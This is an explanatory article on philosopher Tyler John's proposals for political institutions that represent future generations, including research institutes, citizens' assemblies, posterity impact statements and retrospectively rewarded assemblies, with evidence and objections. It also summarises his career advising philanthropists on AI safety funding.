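# Tyler John on political institutions for future generations and philanthropy for AI safety and governance

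## Tyler John's career and the problem of short-sighted government

Tyler M. John is a philosopher who works on how governments could take account of people who will live long after the next election, and how private donors could reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021, he and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed four reforms of national government. He also designed an assembly whose members would receive rewards years after leaving office, based on the effects of their decisions. *The Foundation Layer* (2026) sets out his strategy for philanthropists who want to make AI safer.

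### From political philosophy to grantmaking

John wrote his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University in New Jersey on political philosophy and institutional design, according to his Longview Philanthropy staff biography, *Dr Tyler John*. The notes to the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian (with Tyler John)* (2025) list his research topics at Rutgers: political legitimacy, animal ethics, rights and consequentialism (the view that results determine whether an act is right), the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, and mechanism design for the benefit of future generations. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested people will produce it. This approach carried over into his political proposals, which mostly change what officials know or stand to gain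 and rely little on officials becoming better people.

By 2021, while still a doctoral candidate, John was head of research at Longview Philanthropy, a British nonprofit that advises major donors free of charge. That year he and Longview's founder, Natalie Cargill, published *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of eleven essays for policymakers and donors. The contributors include philosophers, politicians, a former head of Britain's Home Civil Service and the Astronomer Royal. Several chapters deal with British government, others with pandemics, climate risk and AI safety. John's chapter, written with MacAskill, explains why governments plan so badly for the long term.

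The editors wanted to persuade donors that modest sums can achieve a lot in politics. Their main example is a parliamentary group for future generations in Britain, whose co-coordinator, Sam Hilton, wrote the chapter on it. With the equivalent of one full-time employee for one year, the group helped create a bill on the well-being of future generations, opened an inquiry into long-term policymaking, pressed Parliament to set up a committee on risk and enlisted seventy-five parliamentarians. These are gains in attention and access, reported by someone who worked for them. It is harder to establish whether policy changed as a result.

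John then led Longview's grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI. According to Clearer Thinking, he advised donors there on more than $60 million in grants for AI safety, protection against biological threats and long-term economic growth. He then worked independently for a time. A comment on the funding platform Manifund approved a grant for that work, citing his record at Longview as a reason to let him experiment. In August 2025 he was a visiting scholar at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and an adviser to several philanthropists. By February 2026 he was Senior AI Program Officer at the Effective Institutions Project and managed a fund built on his donor strategy, according to the project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*. The project was founded in 2021, and its chief executive is Ian David Moss. His biography in the Skoll Foundation's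 *Ian David Moss* describes it as a philanthropic advisory and research organisation.

A philanthropic adviser works for people who have a great deal of money to give and little time to study where it should go. The adviser learns the field, finds organisations that could use the money, judges their plans and staff, and recommends a sum to the donor, who decides. A grantmaker does much the same investigation for an institution or a pooled fund, and either makes the decision or takes it to a board that does. John has done both jobs, so the $60 million is money he helped to direct rather than money he controlled.

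In the podcast interview, John described his occupation by saying, "I help philanthropists understand AI safety and security." Staff at his present employer, the Effective Institutions Project, educate donors about AI and recommend grants to them, according to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*. They also helped run a workshop for funders who together planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. The organisation's recruitment notice, *(Senior) Program Officer / Correspondent*, sought journalists to work as program officers, investigating how major institutions operate and where pressure could change them. The organisation expected to oversee at least $40 million in grants over two years, across AI governance, peace and security, global health and democracy.

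John came to AI through moral philosophy. He told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that he entered the field as a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should maximise total happiness minus suffering, and wanted to work out systematically how to do the most good. For a while that made him an animal rights activist, because there are so many animals and helping each one costs so little. As AI progress sped up after the release of ChatGPT, he concluded that AI could shape the entire future and that working on it mattered more.

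### Longtermism and the step to politics

That reasoning rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is of great moral importance. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, their chapter of the 2021 book, John and MacAskill argue that future generations will very probably outnumber the present one by thousands or millions to one. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, but the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and the last stars will burn for trillions. John and MacAskill add the premises that future people matter as much as anyone alive now and that present actions can put civilisation on a better or worse course. They conclude that such actions carry enormous moral weight.

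MacAskill, Hilary Greaves and Elliott Thornley go further in a chapter of the same book, where they defend strong longtermism. In the chapter's abstract on the directory PhilPeople, they define this as the claim that impact on the long-run future is in many situations the most important feature of what people do. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, reached a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. He thinks this century is the first in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere, so people alive now have a special responsibility no matter how many people eventually live.

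Many readers balk at the head count. If an action has a tiny chance of helping an astronomical number of people, multiplying the two can make it look better than a certain benefit to somebody in need today. Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. In an example John gave to Greenberg, a person who always maximises expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's worth times its probability) should pay a million dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a quintillion dollars, because the gamble is worth a trillion dollars on average. Many people would refuse, and John conceded that the objection is nasty. He still keeps to expected value because the alternatives look bad too. A rule that ignores small chances, for instance, needs a cutoff somewhere, so a 1 per cent chance of some great good may count for a lot while a 0.99 per cent chance counts for nothing. This is a fair point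 against the rivals, but it gives little positive reason to trust expected value when the probabilities are minute, as the most ambitious versions of longtermism require.

The political argument rests on much weaker assumptions. According to John and MacAskill, elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and official estimates of a law's cost typically cover a few years to a decade. Anyone who gives real weight to people alive in forty years has reason to find these horizons too short. John and MacAskill call this pattern political short-termism, the excessive priority that governments give to near-term benefits over later ones.

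Future people also lack the ordinary means of correcting short-sighted government. Unlike neglected groups among the living, they cannot vote, campaign for the vote, strike, march, sue, or publicly embarrass a minister. They cannot penalize officials in any other way either, and they depend entirely on others to act for them.

John and MacAskill turn to the state, though it has served future generations poorly, because they think nothing else has comparable reach. Governments together spend more than $25 trillion a year, and they are the best available means of solving problems that require many people to act together. John and MacAskill also cite research in law and psychology on how legislation shifts what citizens consider morally acceptable, so changing the law may change attitudes as well as budgets. They think short-termism is a feature of particular political arrangements that people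 could redesign, and redesigning them requires knowing what causes it.

### Why governments neglect the future

John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-sighted government into epistemic, motivational and institutional ones, a scheme they take from earlier work by Simon Caney and by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries. Epistemic causes are gaps or errors in what politicians and voters know, which would lead even well-meaning people to neglect the future. Motivational causes lie in what people want, and would operate even if everybody were well informed. Institutional causes are rules and pressures that stop an informed, well-meaning official from acting, or that make officials less informed and less well-meaning than they would otherwise be. The categories can therefore overlap. For example, an election can both punish a far-sighted minister and discourage the minister from learning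 about distant problems.

Researchers cite uncertainty more than any other epistemic cause of short-sighted government. A government considering spending money to benefit people in 2080 does not know exactly how the policy will work, what the world will look like by then, what those people will want, or whether later governments will keep the policy. Each doubt lowers the expected value of the spending. John and MacAskill call discounting on these grounds rational, though they add in a note that philosophers still dispute whether it is the best model of how to decide about the far future.

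Pure time preference is something else. It means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, apart from any doubt about whether it will come. Economists often call it impatience. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

present weight = p × B ÷ (1 + d)^t

Here B is the size of the benefit, p the probability that it will arrive, t the number of years until it does, and d the yearly rate of pure time preference. Suppose a sea wall would save 1,000 lives in a flood a century from now, and engineers put the chance that it will still be standing and needed at 60 per cent. The wall counts as saving 600 lives if d is zero, but only about 222 if d is 1 per cent a year, even though the benefit and its probability are the same. At that rate, one life today counts as much as about 145 lives in 500 years, or some 21,000 lives in a thousand.

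Better forecasts and engineering can raise p, and a government that discounts for uncertainty should respond by investing more. More information does not change d, which reflects pure time preference. John and MacAskill hold that people have the same moral value whenever they live, so they class pure time preference as a wrongful reason for neglecting the future and place it among the motivational causes.

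Some epistemic failures are not reasonable responses to doubt. People react more strongly to vivid dangers than to abstract statistical trends, and they overrate their ability to control risks they do not understand. They also rely on the recent past because it is much easier to observe than the future. Voters can see how the economy did last year, so it saves effort to judge governments on that and to repeat whatever worked last time. Writing in the first year of COVID-19, John and MacAskill conjecture that this habit may have shaped early decisions about the virus. Officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS, which were earlier coronaviruses, when they could have made a forecast from its own properties, such as how many people each case infects and what share of cases die.

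Research on the motives behind short-termism focuses mostly on impatience. John and MacAskill report broad agreement that political actors have a positive rate of pure time preference and that it contributes substantially to short-termism. They report little agreement on how strong it is, how it changes over time, or whether anyone can alter it. Partiality also causes short-termism, even without impatience. Officials who favour their family, friends and community will favour people alive now over those born centuries later. This partiality is hard to remove because such loyalty is often admirable in private life, and one cannot simply ask people to stop caring about those close to them. Procrastination and the tendency to ignore whatever is out of sight also contribute.

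Elections come first among the institutional causes of short-sighted government. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they prefer policies with quick, visible benefits they can take credit for, and they hide or postpone the costs. John and MacAskill acknowledge some dissent, citing Nathaniel Beck's 1982 paper on whether a political business cycle exists. Parties and politicians also depend on firms for money and economic support, and short-sighted firms push governments to be short-sighted too. The 24-hour news cycle pressures politicians to react instantly, party polarisation makes cooperation harder, and legislators vote on enormous omnibus bills before anyone can discuss them properly.

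Accounting rules can produce the same result without any scheming by politicians. A dam repair might cost $1 billion now and prevent $3 billion of damage, beginning in the twelfth year. If the official estimate stops after ten years, even a conscientious finance minister who reads every page will find the repair listed as a pure loss and its postponement as a saving. John and MacAskill observe that such short budget windows, together with performance targets that reward quick results, encourage leaders to bring benefits forward and push costs back.

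John and MacAskill do not estimate how much each cause contributes. They note which causes scholars discuss most, but that is a poor guide to which matter most, so a reformer cannot learn from their analysis where to begin. The analysis does give grounds for doubting that any single remedy would be enough. A research office could inform legislators about the dam without reducing their fear of losing their seats, and longer terms would not make them less partial to the living. John and MacAskill therefore recommend a variety of reforms aimed at different causes.

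Even a government that was informed, patient and safe from defeat could not bind its successors. If it asked citizens to pay a new tax into a fund for the 2060s, they might care about the 2060s and still refuse because they expect a later government to spend the money on something else. Researchers call this institutional problem temporal inconsistency. John and MacAskill cite studies in which trust in government is an important driver of people's willingness to pay taxes for public goods. Where trust is low, voters will oppose long-term investments that they would support if the money were sure to be spent as promised.

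## The four reforms proposed with William MacAskill

John and MacAskill think governments could adopt three advisory reforms immediately: research institutes inside government, a permanent citizens' assembly for the future, and compulsory reports on the long-run effects of new laws. More tentatively, they propose a legislative chamber with a veto, as an example of what reformers might aim for over decades or centuries. In a March 2020 talk, *Representing future generations*, John said he had found about 40 proposals in the literature, not many of them very good. He preferred those that would have large effects, survive a change of government, rest on strong evidence and serve as a public symbol of the future's importance.

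### Research institutes inside government

The institutes would reduce ignorance about the future by publishing regular reports on long-term trends, summarising research in a form legislators can use, estimating the effects of policies, and pointing out important matters that get no attention before an election. John also wants them to keep archives of who supported which policy and what the policy did. Politicians who expect such a record would have a motive to think ahead as well as the information to do so.

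When readers asked why universities could not do this work, John answered that most governments have too much expert advice and do not know whom to trust, so they need one or a few reliable bodies to sort it. To protect those bodies from political pressure, John and MacAskill would let them set their own research agenda and would have professional associations choose the researchers. The legislature could also have a duty to read the bodies' reports and respond.

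Their main evidence is the record of the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies on subjects from health science to space technology. According to a 1990 study for the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 91 per cent of congressional staff found the office's reports useful or very useful. John and MacAskill also quote an estimate that the office's work on synthetic fuels in the 1980s helped save about $60 billion.

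The 91 per cent figure measures how many staff found the reports useful, not how many votes the office changed. People can find a report useful because it supplies arguments for something they already believe. The $60 billion figure is more useful to a reformer, but it depends on what Congress would have spent without the studies, and the word "helped" leaves unclear how much credit the office deserves.

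Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is their other example. John and MacAskill report that it has influenced the civil service and made the country more receptive to warnings about unlikely disasters, citing a 2018 study by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan. The centre is in the prime minister's office, which probably makes officials more likely to listen to it but is hard to reconcile with their advice to keep institutes separate from existing government offices. Reformers may have to trade access against independence, and neither example shows how to get both.

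### A futures assembly

Information alone does little to counter the influence of elections, party loyalty and campaign donors, so John and MacAskill also propose a futures assembly, a permanent citizens' assembly with a mandate to represent future generations. Randomly chosen citizens would deliberate and advise the government. The assembly would have 50 to 250 full-time members serving for about two years, long enough to learn the subject and short enough to make them poor targets for lobbyists. They would earn roughly what national legislators earn, which should make bribes less tempting and let people of any income take part. They would choose their own topics and summon experts, and the government could reject their advice.

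A government that rejected it would seem to be ignoring an informed public, because the assembly would resemble the population. A larger assembly would resemble it more closely. If citizens split evenly on a question, a simple random draw of 50 people will land within about 14 percentage points of the true division 95 per cent of the time, and a draw of 250 within about 6. A minority making up 2 per cent of the population would have nobody in the smaller assembly about 36 per cent of the time, and in the larger one less than 1 per cent of the time. John recommends stratifying the draw so that groups get their proper share of seats, but organisers can do this only for traits they measure.

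A more basic difficulty is that the assembly would mirror the current population while speaking for future people. Nothing in the design rewards members for doing that well. John accepted this when readers raised it. He assumes that nearly everyone already cares somewhat about future people, and expects members to act on that concern if they don't face elections, fundraising and party discipline. This is plausible over the members' own lifetimes and much less so over centuries. His later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, proposes an assembly with an explicit incentive.

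The evidence for assemblies comes from ones set up for other purposes. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of 100 that began in 2016, considered abortion, climate change, population ageing and several other questions. Its deliberations led to a referendum to remove the constitutional ban on abortion and, according to John and MacAskill, substantially shaped the national Climate Action Plan. This is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can influence a government on subjects politicians would rather avoid, but weaker evidence of concern for the future, since the members had not been asked to speak for later generations. Climate Assembly UK, whose 110 members discussed how Britain could reach net zero emissions by 2050, had not finished when John and MacAskill wrote, so it showed only that parliamentary committees were willing to use the method.

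### Posterity impact statements

Posterity impact statements would require anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years to publish a report on those effects, so that they are part of the debate on the bill. John and MacAskill take the idea from environmental impact statements, which many governments require before a project that could damage water, heritage sites or other protected places. The developer must assess the damage and commit to a plan for reducing it, and can be held legally liable for an inaccurate assessment or for failing to follow the plan.

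Liability for harm to posterity could be soft or hard. Under soft liability, a legislator who proposes a harmful bill suffers only embarrassment, which an opposing party can increase by citing the statement. Hard liability adds a formal penalty, such as an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. If a law permitted a new kind of waste store with a 1 per cent chance of a leak costing $50 billion, the expected damage would be $500 million. The premium would be about that much, giving the bill's sponsors a strong reason to redesign the store. John and MacAskill would also let expected benefits offset expected costs, so that legislators get credit for foresight.

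They found a precedent in Lord John Bird's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, then before the House of Lords. Under the bill, British public bodies proposing a change in policy or spending would have to either assess its impact on future generations or publish their reasons for not doing so. The assessment would have to cover people living at least 25 years ahead. John praised the bill but objected to a fixed horizon, because politicians can push costs just beyond any window, and a 25-year window makes this harder without preventing it. He and MacAskill want an open-ended period with no pure time preference.

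Assessments are harder to check when they cover longer periods. An ecologist can test a forecast about a river within a few years, but legislators who rely on a forecast about 2150 will be dead before anyone can check it, and hard liability would still require someone to set a premium based on it. A bill's opponents could exploit the doubt. John said in 2020 that not a lot could go wrong unless the statements became obstructive. He later conceded that people have often used environmental assessments to block projects on spurious grounds. He considered having an independent research institute write the statements, but remained unsure how to stop them from becoming a partisan weapon. Soft liability looks like the safer start, since a wrong forecast would embarrass a legislator but not cost them money.

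### An upper house, and the case for starting weak

Unlike research, advice and soft liability, an upper house would not leave elected politicians free to carry on as before. John and MacAskill propose a legislature whose lower house serves people alive today and whose upper house serves all future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people from both houses. A lottery among eligible voters, a method political theorists call sortition, would fill the upper house. Some seats might be reserved for experts in different fields.

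The house would agree on measurable long-term goals with an independent, non-partisan body and update them when predictions proved wrong. Its only constitutional job would be to set and pursue those goals, and members would have to cite them whenever they defended a decision in public. The state would set each member's pension decades later, based on progress toward the goals or the judgment of the upper house sitting at that time, so members would need to be young enough to live to collect it.

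This design has problems even in theory. Members would help to write the goals that determine their pensions, so they would gain by choosing easy ones. John also reports Danny Bressler's point that public servants want financial security late in life, which a pension of uncertain size takes away. And although a veto can stop a harmful law, it can't force the lower house to pass a helpful one. If the lower house refused to pay for a dam repair, the upper house could only block other bills until the lower house gave way, which would probably lead to deadlock.

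John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and think it would need a more future-minded culture than any modern nation has. They also favor postponing it because of two past cases. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. They infer that offices with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Weaker institutions should last longer, and could meanwhile get citizens used to the idea that the future deserves a place in government.

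Two abolished offices are weak evidence for a general rule, and the OTA counts against it, since Congress abolished that office even though it had no power to block anything. Limited power may well lower the risk of repeal, but there are too few cases to tell by how much.

Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering raised a different doubt in a 2020 essay, *Representing future generations in the political process*. If the political will to consider future generations exists, special institutions seem unnecessary, and if it does not, people will not agree to create them. John replied in the forum discussion that the same reasoning would make it pointless to give women the vote or outlaw discrimination. He thinks legal reform changes what people find acceptable, which creates support for further reform. Baumann liked this point and said he had not meant to endorse the objection strongly.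 The comparison with women's suffrage is limited, though, because women could use the vote to defend what they had won, while reforms for future people can survive only with the support of living voters, whose neglect made the reforms necessary.

### Experience in Wales, the EU and the UN

Wales has used the weak approach since before John and MacAskill's chapter was published. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the results in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), drawing on evidence from public bodies, campaigners and nearly 350 citizens.

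The committee found good practice in places but little system-wide change. The Auditor General for Wales had reached a similar view in 2025, finding that the Act was influencing longer-term planning and day-to-day decisions but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit thought. Several witnesses, including the former commissioner Sophie Howe, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it is difficult to trace a particular decision to the Act. The Welsh Government had only begun to plan a full evaluation. The main evidence that the Act has changed decisions is therefore the judgement of auditors and participants, who are well placed to judge but cannot observe what officials would have done without it.

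The commissioner's strongest power is to open a formal review of a public body, which must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them. Commissioners have used this power twice, although Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to prompt action. One witness said the office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The money comes from the ministers whom the commissioner is supposed to hold to account.

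Many witnesses wanted tougher enforcement. Others, including health bodies, feared that officials would then focus on compliance and stop cooperating. Two researchers reminded the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that Israel's commissioner could delay legislation and that the office lasted a single term. The committee chose a moderate change, asking the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. So far, Wales supports John and MacAskill's prediction about survival better than their hopes for influence. The office has lasted ten years, but the usual complaint is that it lacks enforcement power.

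Wales also has a modest version of their research reform. Ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each election, and a new one is due after the 2026 vote, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

The European Union adopted its first strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) lists a "youth check" on policies, foresight tools and an index of fairness. While preparing the strategy, officials consulted 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states, who made 24 recommendations. The panel resembled a futures assembly in its size and random selection, but its task was to advise on one strategy. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC), which had campaigned for such a strategy for years, welcomed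 it with reservations. In *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, JESC criticises the Commission for never defining fairness between generations, and for relying mostly on coordination and dialogue while it rolls back rules on sustainability reporting.

World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024, and the Secretary-General proposed a special envoy to promote it. Officials have drawn up the envoy's terms of reference and budget, according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, an entry in the United Nations' progress tracker. But nobody had the job by August 2026, Tilbury (2026) reported in *Future Generations in Global Governance*. Tilbury thinks less visible work may prove just as important, such as a network of staff across UN bodies who would promote long-term thinking. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* listed that network as in progress, with a deadline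 of June 2026.

The Netherlands has a "Generation Test" for policy, which is similar to the posterity impact statement. *One year in practice*, from the School of International Futures (SOIF), credits the test with helping officials apply fairness between generations consistently. SOIF campaigns for the UN declaration, so this is a supporter's assessment. The EU and the UN both plan to report on progress in 2028, and those reports will be more informative if they name decisions that changed as a result.

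### The contractualist objection

The longtermist case for these reforms rests largely on the number of future people, but some moral theories, such as contractualism, do not let numbers count that way. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is right if it accords with a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and their objections are compared one at a time, so a hundred people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

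The philosopher Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that many efforts to help the far future fail this test. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease. Giving everyone a cheap pill would remove the risk, but the same money could instead cure one man, Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average (100,000,000 × 0.00005). But each person at risk can complain only of a 0.005 per cent chance of death, while Arthur faces near-certain death, so his complaint outweighs each of theirs.

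One could reply that about 5,000 actual people will die without the pill, each with as strong a complaint as Arthur's. Curran accepts that this reply has force when the risks are independent, but it fails for catastrophes such as an asteroid strike, which kill everybody or nobody. If the disease worked like that, no possible outcome would contain 5,000 deaths. Each of the 100 million people would have a complaint of death, discounted by 99.995 per cent.

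The argument may also count against ordinary disaster protection. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. By the same reasoning, a government should treat one dying patient and leave the city unprotected, which Curran admits is hard to accept. She replies that a government can judge a whole programme of disaster protection together, since over many disasters it will very probably save lives. Alternatively, engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes, so the chance that such a building saves somebody rises the longer it stands. The chance that an attempt to steer the far future succeeds doesn't rise with time in this way, because the doubt is about whether such attempts work at all.

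These replies help John and MacAskill more than they help the most ambitious longtermists. A research institute is a standing programme that would advise on many decisions, often about the next few decades, a period for which Curran thinks people can make reasonable estimates. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, add that institutions typically have a much larger chance of making a difference than individuals do, so the case for reforming them relies less on tiny probabilities. A contractualist could therefore support much of John and MacAskill's programme, though not because trillions of people may one day exist.

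### Democratic legitimacy

Unlike an advisory assembly, an upper house with a veto would take power from voters, and its members would be chosen by lottery. As Schmidt and Barrett summarise them, common theories of legitimacy require a state to have the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that it can justify to every reasonable citizen. If living citizens reject long-term priorities, as they may well do, the upper house would overrule them for the sake of future people who never appointed it.

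John has argued that legitimacy may require representing future people. Rulers owe their subjects a justification because they coerce, dominate or subordinate them. He claims that whichever of these relations matters, it also holds between present governments and future people. Schmidt and Barrett cite a counterargument from Ludvig Beckman, who denies that present governments rule future people, because future people can repeal or amend today's laws. Beckman's argument is persuasive for statutes, but much less so for the loss of a species or a failed waste store, which later parliaments cannot undo by changing the law.

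Future people cannot choose or dismiss the members of this upper house, even if they ought to have representation. Hyams (2022), in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, proposed selecting representatives by criteria that future people would hypothetically accept, but living people would still have to apply those criteria. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, expects the representation of future generations to remain inadequate. Thompson, in *Representing future generations*, proposes a less ambitious approach in which living people act as trustees of the democratic process.

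Some longtermists might answer that the stakes are high enough to override these scruples. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a government in a permanent state of emergency could lock in bad values or slide into lasting totalitarian rule, and they note that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. This is a reason to begin with advisory reforms, even if a stronger body could survive an election, because an adviser has to persuade the public and the public can reject the advice.

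### Not knowing what future people will need

Even a legitimate representative would have to know what to ask for. In the discussion of *Representing future generations in the political process*, John agreed with Baumann that predicting the interests of future generations is a key problem, which gets harder the further ahead they live. This is why he favours research bodies and posterity impact statements, which give officials information and a reason to look for more.

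People in 2200 will almost certainly want to avoid famine and plague, but it is harder to tell which present policies will help them, as one of John's examples shows. He suggested that governments might tax activities that do long-term harm, such as using up helium, which rockets and hospital scanners need. People had briefly worried that the US helium reserve would run out, but there turned out to be much more helium than they had thought. A tax set during that scare would have made hospitals pay more because of a shortage that didn't happen.

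A research institute can correct such a forecast in its next report, while a tax or a constitutional mandate takes longer to undo. Schmidt and Barrett therefore suggest that reformers with limited foresight might do best to make institutions good at experimenting and learning, rather than try to settle now what the distant future requires. They also suggest that experts may be hardly better than anyone else at judging the far future, so a large and varied group of citizens might do as well as specialists, which would favour a futures assembly. But its members serve for two years, so they will have left long before they could see the results of their advice and learn from their mistakes.

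## An assembly rewarded by its successors

John and MacAskill's futures assembly gives its members no reward for serving future people well. John looked for such a reward in his dissertation, *Chronopolitanism* (2022), and developed the idea in two book chapters. The earlier chapter, *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* (2023), starts with the simpler remedy, favoured by many reformers, of giving young people more political power.

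### Why extra votes for the young would do little

John argues that shifting political power toward the young would probably not make policy more far-sighted, because young people do not consistently prefer far-sighted policies. Reformers have proposed lowering the voting age, giving younger people's votes extra weight, reserving seats in parliament for the young, and even taking the vote away from the elderly. Their rationale is that a 20-year-old can expect to live another sixty years, and so seems likely to care more than an 80-year-old about the distant consequences of a law. John does not think unfairness rules these ideas out, because if votes count for more in youth, everyone who lives a full life gets the same total influence.

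Researchers measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Among the studies John cites, five found that people discount the future more as they age, six found that they discount it less, and three found no relationship. Many of these studies used delays of under a year, too short for life expectancy to matter much, but the three with delays of ten years or more also had conflicting results. Other research supports his reading. The meta-analysis *Aging and Economic Preferences* combined 125 results and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and time preference, so age accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in time preference. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, tested 461 American adults with delays of up to ten years and found that the older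 ones discounted the future less.

Patience with money may be a poor guide to voting, so John also looks at how people vote. Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 Swiss referendums and 82 international ones, and concluded that people vote for what suits their own stage of life. Most of these votes were about issues such as schools, sports facilities and unemployment, where young and old want different things now, so they provide little evidence about concern for the future. On environmental questions, a 20-year-old Swiss voter was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the green option, while the international study found no clear pattern. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about an imaginary pension reform that would raise taxes and cut benefits for 5 or 40 years to avoid worse later. Age made no discernible difference to their answers. People were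 reluctant mainly because they doubted that the reform would work and that later politicians would stick to it.

This evidence shows no consistent link between age and far-sighted voting, but it doesn't rule out a link in some cases. As John concedes, a 10 per cent difference could decide a close vote on energy, and some generations may be unusually far-sighted. Still, extra votes look like a weak remedy for short-termism. *Empowering the young in an aging democracy* also finds these proposals inadequate, but on grounds of democratic equality. It argues that they either liken youth to the oppression of marginalised groups or rely too heavily on elections.

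The young do have one dependable advantage in that most of them will be alive in 30 years. John would therefore draw a citizens' assembly from voters under 40 and pay its members a bonus 30 years later, based on how their policies turned out. He also suggests, more speculatively, that because deliberating together builds empathy, young members might come to identify with their generation more than with a party.

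### How the chain of rewards would work

John calls such delayed rewards retrospective accountability. They address the lack of accountability that makes Setälä doubt anyone can adequately represent future generations. People living in 2060 cannot vote out the officials of 2030, but they could decide part of those officials' pensions.

A single audit extends the officials' horizon by about 30 years. John extends it further in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* by linking the audits into a chain. Each assembly sets the bonus of the one about 30 years earlier, based on how good that assembly's policies were and how well it judged its own predecessor. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published the chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* under a different title.

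Suppose the assembly of 2030 advises the government to postpone repairs to a dam. The assembly of 2060 might want to overlook this, but the assembly of 2090 will mark it down if it does. Members in 2060 therefore have a reason to judge the advice as people in 2090 would want, which gives members in 2030 a reason to think 60 years ahead. More audits could extend the horizon again.

The chain is limited because the 2060 assembly can observe only 30 years of results and has to rely on forecasts for everything later. The 2090 assembly can check those forecasts, but by then the members from 2030 already have their money. So events in 2130 affect their pay only through what people in 2060 expect.

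### The new assembly and its scoring rules

John's later assembly is larger and sits for longer than the 2021 version. It would have roughly 100 to 600 members, each serving a single term of three to five years. Its powers would still be mostly advisory, which is meant to lower the risk of repeal. John mentions stronger powers it might one day have, such as forcing a vote on a bill or delaying a harmful one, subject to the courts or a large majority of legislators.

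The chapter does not restrict membership to the young, so a 70-year-old member would have to reach 100 to collect the bonus. John suggests several remedies, including an age limit and paying the bonus to members' children. The state could also reward members after death by supporting their projects or communities, though he says nobody yet knows how strongly such promises would motivate people.

New members would train for about a year, and their training would include judging the earlier assembly. Independent archivists would record past decisions and the deliberations behind them, and track slow trends that people tend to overlook. Experts would give seminars, and a research staff, possibly larger than the assembly, would investigate whatever members asked. A publicity team would explain the assembly's work, and the archivists' published notes would let outsiders check its claims.

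The auditors would use two levels of scoring rules. The general rules would restate the assembly's duties to promote the welfare of future generations and to judge its predecessor well. Each assembly would also set more specific targets, such as for carbon dioxide levels, inequality or the size of the world's nuclear arsenal. The auditors would score an assembly both on how well it chose its targets and on whether it met them, so members would gain less from choosing easy targets than they would under the 2021 pension plan.

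To stop members from changing the rules in their own favour, John would require large majorities in two successive assemblies for any change, which would take effect only under the third. But the third assembly could take office within ten years, and members are audited after about 30 years. They could still loosen the rules for their own audit unless the auditors had to apply the rules in force when those members took office.

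Auditors also need to know whether to judge a decision by its results or by the information available when the assembly made it. Judging by results alone would be especially misleading for rare catastrophes, since good precautions against them usually look unnecessary afterwards. If an assembly persuades the government to stockpile vaccines against a pandemic that has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next 30 years, there will probably be no pandemic, and the auditors will see wasted money. Judging by the information available at the time avoids this problem, but the auditors have to reconstruct what people knew decades earlier. It may also excuse members who never tried to learn more. John leaves the choice open, but wants a system that encourages members to seek new information.

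The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters judge the past badly because they know too little to assign credit and blame correctly and are swayed by irrelevant events such as shark attacks. John replies that the most important finding in this research failed to replicate, and that his auditors would have years to reach a judgment, with help from archivists and experts. The second reply is stronger, because a failed replication does not show that voters judge well. But even well-informed auditors would have to separate the effects of an assembly's advice from everything else that happened over 30 years, which is already hard to do for the Welsh Act.

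### A chain with a known end

John analyses two versions of the chain. In the "Final Tribunal of Justice", everyone knows which assembly will be the last. Nobody will judge that assembly, so the scheme gives it no incentive to judge fairly.

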